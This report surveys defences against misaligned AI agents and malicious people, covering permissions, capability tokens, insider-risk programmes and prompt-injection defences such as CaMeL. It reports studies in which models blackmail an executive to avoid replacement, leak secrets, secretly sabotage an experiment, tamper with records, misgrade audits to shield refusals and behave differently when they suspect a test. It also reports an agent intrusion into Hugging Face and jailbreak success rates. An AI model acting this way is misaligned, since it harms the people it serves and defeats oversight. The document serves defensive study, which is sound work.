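# Institutional and system-level defences against misaligned AI and malicious people

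## What are these defences, and whom are they meant to stop?

Institutional and system-level defences are arrangements outside an AI model, such as permissions, approvals, audits, markets, laws and infrastructure, that prevent or contain serious harm by people, AI systems or both acting together. Developers also train models to behave well, but these defences have to work even when that training fails. Similarly, a bank that limits how much one clerk can transfer is protected equally against a dishonest clerk, a careless clerk and a thief with an honest clerk's password, and it does not need to know which one it is dealing with.

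In this report, a misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developer or user did not intend. Researchers' definitions vary. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), for example, defines alignment by the developer's intentions alone. A malicious actor is a person, group or state that sets out to cause harm, with or without AI. An insider is anyone, human or machine, with legitimate access they could abuse.

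An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, describes an agent as a language model plus its tools, external data sources, a memory and a planning procedure. Some agents can start other agents to handle parts of a job. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

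### Five threats

An outsider may use AI as a tool, as when a criminal has a chatbot write malicious code to break into a computer system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, criminal groups and attackers with ties to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

Insiders have an advantage because the company has already given them access. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, an employee outside the trusted IT group asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent carries out both requests because its permissions allow it to.

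A misaligned AI can do harm even when no malicious person is involved. The harm may be small. In the case behind GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The harm may also be large. OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

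A stranger can hijack an agent that is working properly for someone else, usually through prompt injection. The stranger plants text in something the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, an agent that monitors a company's email might read a message telling it to download malware, and do so. This can work because text the agent fetches from outside goes into the same prompt as its principal's instructions.

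Malicious people and misaligned AI systems can also work together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to somewhere outside the developer's control.

That paper is the safety plan of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues divide the dangers largely by who, if anyone, means harm:

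- Misuse: the user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. "Knowingly" is broad here and covers, for example, an instinctive bias that training left behind.
- Mistakes: the AI system causes harm without realising it, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
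- Structural risks: harm comes out of the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues think standard safety engineering, such as testing, can deal with most mistakes. They also think structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer is badly placed to create.

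Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything. Some of the five threats fit the scheme poorly. When a stranger hijacks an agent, the adversary is neither the user, as in misuse, nor the AI, as in misalignment. An employee who abuses access without involving an AI system falls outside the scheme altogether, though the damage may be identical. For cases where a malicious person and a misaligned AI work together, Shah and colleagues suggest applying the remedies for both and leave anything specific to the combination to future work. That gap is a good reason to start from the harm and ask what would block it, whoever is behind it.

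### Why the defender often cannot tell

Defenders see actions, and the same action can have very different causes. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates this with an invented company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and gains the agent's authority to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its job. A dishonest employee steering the agent, or an agent that had drifted from its purpose, could leave much the same entries.

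Hugging Face was in roughly this position in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but the company did not know which model the system used. It thought the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one running without any. It had already reported the matter to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still referred to "the attacker's agents". The next day, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, under test with their usual reluctance to help with hacking deliberately reduced. Neither of Hugging Face's guesses had been right, and there was no attacker in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *The Hugging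 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) counts the episode as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

There had been one hint that the intruder was not human. A co-founder of Hugging Face told the Wall Street Journal that it browsed cybersecurity datasets and did not look for anything a human attacker could sell, as Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. This is weak evidence, since a spy might have browsed the same files.

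When Hugging Face's staff submitted records of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone mounting one. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

Telling misalignment from a mistake is no easier from the outside, because the difference is in what the system had registered before it acted. Hugging Face could see only what OpenAI's agents did, while OpenAI could read their written reasoning. In one passage an agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized", and the intrusion continued anyway.

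This is only one incident, though an unusually well-documented one, and many attacks will be easier to attribute. Still, a defence that works only after someone has identified the culprit will sometimes start too late. If the update agent has no power to delete firewall logs, the same restriction stops the insider, the hijacker and the misaligned agent. Identity matters more afterwards, when someone has to choose a remedy, such as arresting a hacker or switching off a model.

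### Four levels of defence

Safeguards against any of these threats can sit at four levels, which the firewall logs example illustrates. First, the model itself may have been trained to refuse the request. Second, software around the model can limit the agent to the permissions its current task requires (known as least privilege) or flag the attempt. Third, the organisation might let only named staff give the agent such orders, and have an auditor check for missing records. Fourth, society adds laws against what the insider did, channels for reporting incidents so that other firms can close the same gap, and services robust enough to keep running while one company recovers.

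Defence in depth means using several safeguards in succession, so that harm requires all of them to fail. If one safeguard misses a tenth of attempts and the next misses a tenth of those that reach it, one attempt in a hundred gets through. But if both miss the same attempts, one in ten still gets through.

The outer three levels matter more because nobody can fully rely on the model. This is clearest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's reach. Whoever downloads one can retrain it on harmful examples or strip out the code that blocks harmful uses, and the developer cannot recall it. Hosting platforms can take copies down, which deters casual misusers, but a determined one can keep a copy or find another. Misusers can therefore remove the model's refusals, which are the first level, and avoid the developer's monitoring, which is part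 of the second. That leaves only the defences that the intended victim and wider society have put in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that first appears behind a company's safeguards will be available without them fairly soon.

Developers have some ways to make open models harder to misuse. According to the same report, removing harmful material from the training data can be about ten times as effective against later tampering as adding defences after training, though the model may lose useful abilities.

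Even when the developer keeps the weights private, users can get past a model's safeguards, sometimes just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into harmless-looking steps. One project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers train models to resist the attacks they know about, but the models may still be vulnerable to others. According to the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), prompt injection attacks succeed less often than they used to, but skilled attackers still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts.

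That figure can be converted into a rate per attempt. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and attempts are independent, then 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, which gives p ≈ 0.067. A safeguard that withstands about 93% of single attempts therefore fails half the time against someone who tries ten times, and about 97% of the time against someone who tries fifty. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent: attackers learn from their failures, and some models are harder to break than others. Still, because repeated attempts can raise the chance of success so much, a monitor that detects them, or a provider that closes the account after the third, can be more useful than a modest improvement in the model's refusals.

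Developers also cannot yet prove that a model is aligned. Behaviour in tests does not reliably predict behaviour in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so a model may behave well in a test only because it recognised the test. Mathematical proofs of safety assume that test conditions match real ones, and nobody can yet scale them to large models. Shah and colleagues hope that developers might one day understand a model's inner workings well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs, but say that the field is far from this. For the models of early 2025, they thought it was enough to argue that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried, and they warned that this argument might soon stop applying. The break-in at Hugging Face was not severe harm as they define it (significant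 harm to humanity), but it makes the argument harder to rely on for cyberattacks.

Guest and colleagues point out that even if someone solved alignment, what they call the bad principal problem would remain, because an AI system perfectly aligned with a malicious principal would serve that principal's purposes better. They also worry that progress on alignment could give people a false sense of security and lead them to skip precautions.

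None of this shows that the outer levels work. OpenAI had isolated its models from the internet, but they got out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates society's preparations as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most of them work against AI-related harms specifically. The case for the outer levels is only that they can fail for different reasons from the model, and that some of them remain in place when the attacker has a model with no safeguards.

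### Two traditions

Most of the defences come from one of two older fields. The first is security engineering. Security engineers assume that attackers will target every component and that some components will be compromised, so they limit what a compromised component can reach, keep logs and plan for recovery. Shah and colleagues apply this approach directly by proposing to treat an AI system as an untrusted insider, with the kind of access control, anomaly detection and auditing that companies already use on staff.

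Institutional design starts from the assumption that officials may serve themselves. James Madison, arguing in 1788 for the proposed constitution of the United States, wrote, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." He argued that a government must be able to control the governed, and that something must then oblige it to control itself. Similarly, a company needs the means to restrain its AI systems, and someone needs the means to restrain the company. The same problem arises when one AI model monitors another, because the monitor may itself be misaligned and fail to report what it detects.

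Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, open with Madison's passage and take it further than most. They argue that civilisation is already a superintelligence made up of human and machine minds, with no single goal. In their view, it tends to serve human preferences, though imperfectly, to the extent that its members deal with one another voluntarily and without violence. They would strengthen those arrangements and distrust any plan to replace them with one well-designed AI or one central authority. But they think this approach requires computer security, because the only limits on an advanced AI system at large would be the rules that other systems enforce on it. If it can break into the computers that enforce them, the rules no longer limit it.

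## How far do defences against people carry over to machines?

Employers depend on people who could cheat them, and over the centuries they have developed ways to manage that risk. Miller and Tulloh (2016) argue in *The Elements of Decision Alignment* that programmers face the same problem. A principal asks an agent (any person or program that acts for it) to do something, and the agent may do something else. Economists who study this problem among people assume that the agent has its own interests, while programmers outside computer security mostly assume that their software isn't malicious and guard against mistakes instead. Miller and Tulloh complain that the two groups hardly read each other's work. Both fields are relevant to AI agents, which are software but may be misaligned, much as an employee may be dishonest.

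Miller and Tulloh sort the principal's defences into six groups. Peterson and colleagues, including Miller, later used the list. In their version, a principal can select the agent, inspect its internals, limit its actions, explain the request, reward cooperation and monitor the effects.

### Six techniques, applied to a clerk and to an AI agent

Suppose a company can give the job of checking and paying suppliers' invoices to either a clerk or an AI agent.

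The first defence is selection. The company can ask the clerk for references and check for a criminal record. An AI agent has no such history, so the company relies instead on the developer's reputation. But it can also test the agent on ten thousand invented invoices, some designed to tempt it into misconduct, before giving it a real one. These tests provide far more evidence than a job interview, although the agent may recognise that it is being tested. The evidence also goes out of date quickly, because a new version of the model has no record of its own.

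An employer cannot inspect a clerk's mind, so it has to inspect the organisation instead. Miller and Tulloh give the example of a business that separates its front office, which makes deals, from its back office, which records and settles them, so that misconduct requires two people to conspire. Barings, a British bank, gave the trader Nick Leeson access to both, and his hidden losses ruined it in 1995. Inspection is much more powerful for ordinary software, because a programmer can sometimes prove that a program cannot attempt a certain act. AI models are somewhere in between. Developers can examine them in ways an employer cannot examine a clerk, but the results fall far short of proof. A developer can read every parameter of a model but cannot yet work out from them what the model will do. Researchers can identify and alter some of what a model represents internally. They can also read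 its written reasoning, though this may not match the process that produced the action.

Limits on actions work for both people and machines. Miller and Tulloh sort an agent's possible acts by whether they benefit or harm the principal and whether they benefit the agent. The most dangerous acts harm the principal and benefit the agent. Strict least privilege would exclude all of these, but nobody can draw the line so exactly. Miller and Tulloh recommend a looser limit, which allows some harmful acts but excludes those that would benefit the agent. For example, a clerk might be able to pay the wrong supplier from an approved list, which would be a nuisance but earn the clerk nothing. The clerk should not be able to add a new supplier and then pay it.

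A computer can enforce such limits on an AI agent more exactly than a manager can enforce them on a clerk. But the company can guess that a dishonest clerk wants money, while it may have no idea what a misaligned AI wants, so it may not know which of the AI's actions would be dangerous. Miller and Tulloh's looser limit depends on knowing which actions are dangerous, so the AI agent probably needs a tighter one.

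Explanation matters because, according to Miller and Tulloh, only the principal knows in detail why it wants something and only the agent knows in detail how to do it. A clerk told to "clear the backlog by Friday" understands that this does not mean paying invoices unread. Software has traditionally done what the user asked for even when the user wanted something else. This gap has narrowed because AI agents handle ordinary language much better than the software of 2016 did. However, understanding a request perfectly does not guarantee that an agent will follow it, and a stranger can insert a different request through prompt injection.

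Rewards and penalties carry over less well than any other defence. A clerk has a salary, hopes for promotion and fears prison. What Miller and Tulloh call an AI model's "incentives" are mainly the scores that shaped it during training. The developer chose those scores, not the company using the model, and they may only approximate what anyone wanted. Once the model is at work, the company has little to offer it or take away.

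A manager might check a sample of a clerk's payments and listen to complaints from suppliers, whereas a company can log and review every step an AI agent takes. If the developer corrects the model, the correction reaches every copy, but reprimanding one clerk doesn't correct the others. However, AI agents can produce so many records that only another AI model can review them all, and that model may have faults of its own.

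Peterson and colleagues think the techniques should make up for one another's weaknesses, so that a strong arrangement can consist of "individually breakable parts". They add that the approach does not depend on how intelligent the agent is. That is true of a limit the agent cannot break, but doubtful for selection and monitoring, which work only while the agent cannot fool the examiner.

### AI models as government insiders

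Governments have the most elaborate defences against their own staff, because someone with access to secrets can do so much damage. These defences still sometimes fail. Robert Hanssen, a senior official at the US Federal Bureau of Investigation, passed counterintelligence to a foreign state and escaped detection for decades.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (June 2026) that the US government should extend these defences to AI models. They wrote the memorandum for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, with a co-author from the AI Policy Network.

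US government documents define an insider risk by authorised access and actions that damage national security. The damage can be done "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agency doesn't have to establish what the insider intended. Pistillo and colleagues think AI models now meet both conditions. The US military runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. To show that models meet the second condition, Pistillo and colleagues match what models have done in experiments to categories in the existing rules. If a model reported classified information to a newspaper without permission, that would be a leak, and if it copied its own weights to an outside server, that might be theft of government property.

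Most of the rules, though, apply to "a person" or to "personnel". An agency must therefore watch an analyst for signs of trouble but may not have to watch a model that reads the same files. Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap and suggest that it may make AI models the greater risk. The gap looks real, but the suggestion is weaker because agencies also have security rules for the software on their networks, which can restrict a model tightly even if no insider programme covers it.

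Pistillo and colleagues also call the risks from AI models and from people "functionally indistinguishable". This is fair for the damage, since a leaked file is just as public whoever leaked it, but it doesn't hold for prevention, because they recommend different measures for each. For people, they list four established measures: judging candidates for access against common guidelines, vetting them continuously afterwards, engaging individuals who seem to be "on the path to a hostile, negligent, or damaging act", and monitoring activity on classified networks. For AI models, they recommend adversarial tests that imitate the particular job, monitoring that can block an action, and controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and the monitoring. The monitoring is much the same, but tests replace the background check, and the measures for AI models include no equivalent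 of talking with a troubled employee.

One good idea from continuous vetting does carry over to models. An agency should decide in advance which behaviour would disqualify a model from access, then check for that behaviour for as long as it uses the model, not only when buying it.

How likely the damage is is a separate question. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in a hostile laboratory test will not necessarily do so at work. Agencies have decades of cases involving people, while much of the evidence on AI models still comes from simulations.

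### What models did in a simulated company

The best-known simulation is a 2025 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It put 16 models from several developers in the role of Alex, an AI agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and was about to have Alex replaced. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning, but nobody told it to blackmail anyone.

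The researchers ran each model 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after a small addition to it.

Removing one motive at a time had more mixed results. When Alex faced replacement by a model with the same goals, Opus 4 still used blackmail in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1 stopped almost entirely. In a separate scenario, the models could leak a military contractor's blueprints to a rival. The company's direction conflicted with the model's goal, but the emails guaranteed that nobody would replace or restrict the model. All 16 models leaked the blueprints, in 4% to 100% of runs. With neither motive present, no model blackmailed anyone and only one run ended in a leak.

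So the misconduct depended on the situation, as it often does with employees. One thing worked differently, though. Employers count on fear of dismissal to keep clerks honest, and in this experiment the prospect of replacement was enough to set some models off. (Dismissed employees can be dangerous too, which is why companies often cancel their passwords first.)

Direct instructions helped only partly. When the researchers added instructions not to endanger anyone, use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, blackmail by Opus 4 fell from 96% to 37%, and leaking fell from 96% to 75%.

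These rates are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in a real office. The researchers repeatedly reworked the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave. They also removed the honest alternatives by writing that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached. The affair and the planned shutdown appeared close together in a short text, which may have encouraged the models to connect them.

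The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. In another 500 runs, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider first whether its situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real (21.4% of the total) and in 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test (64.8% of the total). About 19% of the runs with a stated verdict ended in blackmail, compared with 86% or more when the researchers did not raise the question. The higher rate when the model said the situation was real could mean that tests understate the danger. But its stated belief may not have driven its action, and the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, so the comparison does not show that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail.

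According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on this test. A longer account, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), reports that Anthropic had trained two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on very similar scenarios, which makes their zeros less impressive. In experiments, such training lowered the score without reducing misalignment on other tests, so it can make a problem harder to find without fixing it. The later zeros are better evidence because Anthropic dropped those scenarios from training. Even so, the company says its audits cannot rule out that a Claude model would choose to take catastrophic action.

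A further reason for caution is that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal signs that it had recognised a test (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

Lynch and colleagues also looked for new kinds of failure in more recent models, usually with 20 simulated runs per model. In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Of the eleven other models, one concealed its interference in a single run. Several others paused the experiment without permission but told the team.

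In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an AI agent to help him hide from his investors a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In some other runs, GPT-5.5 secretly warned the investors from the founder's laptop.

In the runs where the agent tampered with records, it was doing what its principal wanted, unlike a disloyal insider. A programme that looks for staff who defy their employer would have missed it. Misaligned AI and obedient AI serving a malicious person need different detection methods, although a rule that no one acting alone may alter the records would stop both.

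Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they adjusted the scenarios while testing them on only some of the models. They mention one comparable act outside the laboratory. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

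### Giving the agent a better option

If situations provoke misconduct, changing the situation may prevent it. Criminologists call this situational crime prevention. It makes an offence harder, riskier or less rewarding, as when a shop locks up expensive goods, rather than trying to change the offender's character. Specialists in insider risk also use the critical pathway model, which describes the stages leading to a harmful act. A person with some predisposition comes under stress and begins to behave worryingly, the employer responds badly or not at all, and the harmful act follows. An attentive employer therefore has several chances to intervene.

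Wiser Human, a research organisation, tested this approach on AI agents. Without retraining any model, it took Anthropic's blackmail scenario and added measures that companies already use with staff, such as compliance bulletins and a channel for escalating concerns. The best of these measures cut the blackmail rate from 38.7% to 0.85% across ten models.

That is about a 45-fold reduction, and it took very few resources. A plausible explanation is that the agent could now pursue its goal by reporting the problem, which made blackmail less useful. Anthropic had also found that models generally took an ethical route when they had one.

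These measures may work less well in practice. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately blocked the honest routes, so part of Wiser Human's success may come from restoring them. A compliance bulletin might also make a model more likely to suspect a test. And Wiser Human tried only one artificial scenario, in which the agent had a grievance that a hearing might settle.

Two of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios suggest what can happen when a hearing does not settle a model's objection. In the background to the research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected twice. The project lead overruled it and restricted its right to post in the team's discussion channel, and the model then turned to sabotage. In the other scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It escalated its concern to the leadership and at first accepted their answer. After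 the product launch, once a colleague had resigned and the evidence had disappeared, it tried to email outside auditors. The system blocked the email, and Claude then helped a hesitant employee raise the question with researchers at other companies.

Both stories follow the critical pathway closely, including the employer's poor response. They also show where the pathway could help. Gemini's objections were on file before the experiment began. A manager who took them as a warning could have removed Gemini's access to the training code as well as its right to complain.

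An escalation channel is therefore worth having, but the company still needs to restrict what an agent can do after it is overruled. Wiser Human similarly presents its measures as an addition to monitoring and constraints.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Vetting works partly because investigators can look into a person's past. Debts, foreign ties or a history of broken rules may give them some idea of how an applicant would behave under pressure. A model has a training history instead, but its developer may not publish it, and nobody can yet use it to judge the model's behaviour in the same way.

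The threat of punishment also does not deter an AI agent as it does a person. A clerk who steals may go to prison and will struggle to find another job. An AI agent has no liberty or career to lose, though courts can punish the company that built or deployed it, which gives that company a reason to be careful.

Copying also makes a large difference. If a company replaces 500 clerks with 500 copies of one AI agent, it loses the clerks' variety. Most clerks would refuse to join a fraud, and one might report it. A message that misleads one copy will probably mislead many others, a problem called correlated failure.

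An AI auditor can also share the fault it is meant to catch. Lynch and colleagues had AI models grade records in which a Claude model had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct grade was "non-compliant", but they told the graders that developers would use that grade to train such refusals away. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade in 85.6% of attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4% and GPT-5.5 in 11.1%. Lynch and colleagues had picked cases that Claude models tend to care about, so other developers' models might do worse on other cases. A human auditor who sympathises with a whistleblower might also overlook a violation, but a company that hires many human auditors is unlikely to find the same sympathies in all of them, as it would with copies of one model.

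The same experiment also shows that a machine is much easier to investigate than a person, because investigators can rerun its decision with one fact changed. Lynch and colleagues repeated the experiment with the warning reversed, so that a grade of "compliant" would now count against the refusals. Opus 4.8's errors fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, although the records and the correct answers were the same. The expected consequences had evidently caused most of its wrong grades.

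Investigators can also test a remedy before anyone relies on it. When Lynch and colleagues let the models decline to give a grade, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 4.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's was still 26.7%. As with the escalation channel, giving the models a permitted alternative removed most of the misconduct but not all of it.

Repeated testing can put a rough upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If it misbehaves with probability p in a given kind of situation, and runs are independent, the chance of seeing n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. After 20 clean runs, the true rate could still be around 14%. After 3,000, it is unlikely to exceed 0.1%. An employer could not test a clerk's honesty that many times. However, the limit holds only for situations like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way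 when it doesn't suspect a test. Even a rate of 0.1% may be too high, because an agent that met the situation a million times would misbehave about a thousand times.

Finally, AI agents act fast. When a person moves along the critical pathway, their employer has time to notice a change and talk to them. In Anthropic's original demonstration, the agent saw that it had seven minutes before its shutdown, compared five options, including doing nothing, and sent Kyle a veiled threat. A weekly review of the logs would have been far too late to prevent this.

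Anthropic recommends requiring human approval for any action with irreversible consequences. It also advises companies to compare the information a model can see with what the people it deals with need to know. Either precaution could have stopped Alex. Without access to Kyle's private correspondence, Alex would have had nothing to threaten him with, and a person who had to approve each message could have blocked the threat.

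## How can permissions limit the harm any actor can do?

Permissions limit what an actor can do, without changing what it wants, by restricting which files, accounts and tools it can use. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, an agent called Alex could read a company's email and write to anyone without approval, a combination that few office jobs require.

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the standard principles in 1975. One is least privilege, which means that every program and every user should have only the permissions they need. Another is complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access. If some requests can skip the check, attackers will look for those requests, and narrow permissions won't help much.

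Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most harm an actor could do with its permissions. This is easy to work out when the harm is a loss of money.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose an AI agent has to pay a supplier's $4,200 invoice from a company account that holds $2,000,000. The simplest arrangement is to give the agent full access to the account. It will probably pay only the invoice. But if a stranger plants instructions in the invoice, an employee tells the agent to pay a friend, or the agent is misaligned, the company could lose all $2,000,000.

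Alternatively, the company's payment system could issue the agent a digital token for this one job. The token allows payments to one named supplier, up to a total of $5,000, and expires after an hour. The largest possible loss is then $5,000, whoever directs the agent. Most thieves would gain nothing, because the money can go only to that supplier. This is close to the looser limit that Miller and Tulloh recommend.

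The $5,000 figure holds only under certain conditions. The cap must apply to the total paid, because 400 separate payments of $5,000 would empty the account. The bank must check the token at every payment. The agent must not be able to alter the token, issue itself another, or reach the money another way, such as with a password in a file it can read. The token protects only the account, so an agent that can read the customer database can still leak the data.

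### Capabilities and the confused deputy

The token is an example of a capability, which in computer security means an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and gives its holder the authority to use it. (AI researchers normally use the word for something a model can do.) Most computer systems instead keep a list of who may use each resource and check the identity of whoever asks. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described capabilities in 1966.

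Identity checks can fail when one actor works on behalf of another. The programmer Norm Hardy gave the classic example in 1988. A company let customers use its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to the folder where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing records. A customer told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the output overwrote the billing records.

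Hardy called this the confused deputy problem. The compiler was using the company's authority to carry out a customer's request, and nothing in the system distinguished the company's authority from the customer's. With capabilities, the customer would have had to supply a token for the output file with the request. Since the customer had no token for the billing file, the compiler could not have written to it on the customer's behalf.

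Prompt injection turns an AI agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own access. The stranger who plants the malicious text can't access the company's account, but the agent can. Capabilities, which are tokens that each grant specific access, help only if the agent receives them task by task. An agent that holds tokens for every supplier at once is much easier to misuse.

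### Keeping the model out of the trusted base

Every limit depends on some components working properly. Security engineers call these components the trusted computing base and try to keep it small, because a flaw in any of them can break the limit. For the invoice agent, the trusted computing base includes the system that issues tokens and the bank's software that checks them. It doesn't include the AI model, so the cap holds however badly the model behaves.

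If the company merely instructed the agent never to pay more than $5,000, the model would become part of the trusted base. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that this is much weaker because a language model may respond differently to the same prompt, whereas a processor's memory protection works the same way every time. If a model enforces a rule correctly 99% of the time, attackers can automate the search for the other 1%. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a foundation.

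Isolation reduces the number of rules that have to work. If an AI agent runs on a machine with no connection to the payroll system, the company doesn't need to rely on a rule to keep the agent away from payroll. But most isolated systems keep a few connections, and an attacker may get out through one of them.

Least privilege is harder to apply to AI agents than to ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's job changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one entry in a list of software problems. The agent needs permission only to open that entry and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the entry, the agent needs different permissions. Something has to work out what those are, and by then the agent may have read text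 that a stranger planted.

The rules also have to apply to something that shows what an action will do. Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing, and a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish paying a bill from cancelling it. A system called ceLLMate therefore applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites, where the effect is clearer.

A company can avoid some of these difficulties by giving the agent a narrower job. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers, describes a general trade-off between flexibility and security. It rates agents on seven features, including what outside data an agent reads, which tools it uses and who decides the order of its steps. An invoice agent could follow steps its developer fixed in advance, use two or three known tools and keep no memory between jobs. It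 would be less useful than a general assistant, but the company would have far fewer permissions to set correctly.

### Separating instructions from data

Narrow permissions limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but they don't prevent the hijacking, and some tasks need broad permissions. Another kind of defence tries to keep the agent from following instructions in outside text. The programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which reads only the user's request and decides what to do, and a quarantined model, which reads outside text but has no tools.

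CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice:

1. The privileged model, which never sees the invoice, writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. The quarantined model reads the invoice and extracts those two values.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program. For every value, it records where the value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), the description of a later system based on CaMeL, explains.
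4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against the company's policies. For example, a policy might block a payment if the account number came from an email and not from the company's register of suppliers.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, no email is sent, because the program has no step that sends email. The policies deal with attacks that leave the program's steps unchanged, such as replacing the supplier's account number with a thief's.

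Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks and attacks, while completing a comparable number of tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They ran 16 tasks three times with each of two models, and CaMeL completed 66 of the 96 runs with its policy checks off but only 36 with them on. When they added attacks, 5 of 622 succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 with them on.

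Most of the protection therefore came from separating the two models. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the program for the user's task would never use. The policy checks stopped the remaining 1% or so of attacks but also prevented CaMeL from completing almost half of the tasks it otherwise could. That looks like a bad trade, but the benchmark uses a fixed set of nine attacks, whereas a real attacker would concentrate on whatever still worked.

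Sixteen tasks is a small sample, and Garby and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system. But they also cite another group's test on AgentDojo's workplace messaging tasks, in which that group's system completed 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. So the drop in completed tasks is probably not limited to one system or one set of tasks.

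Restricting how an agent uses untrusted data makes it much less useful, because ordinary work often requires acting on such data. An agent can't pay an invoice, for example, without using the details in it. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets the privileged model approve specific pieces of untrusted data in its plan before the agent has read them. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when CaMeL ran without its policies, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

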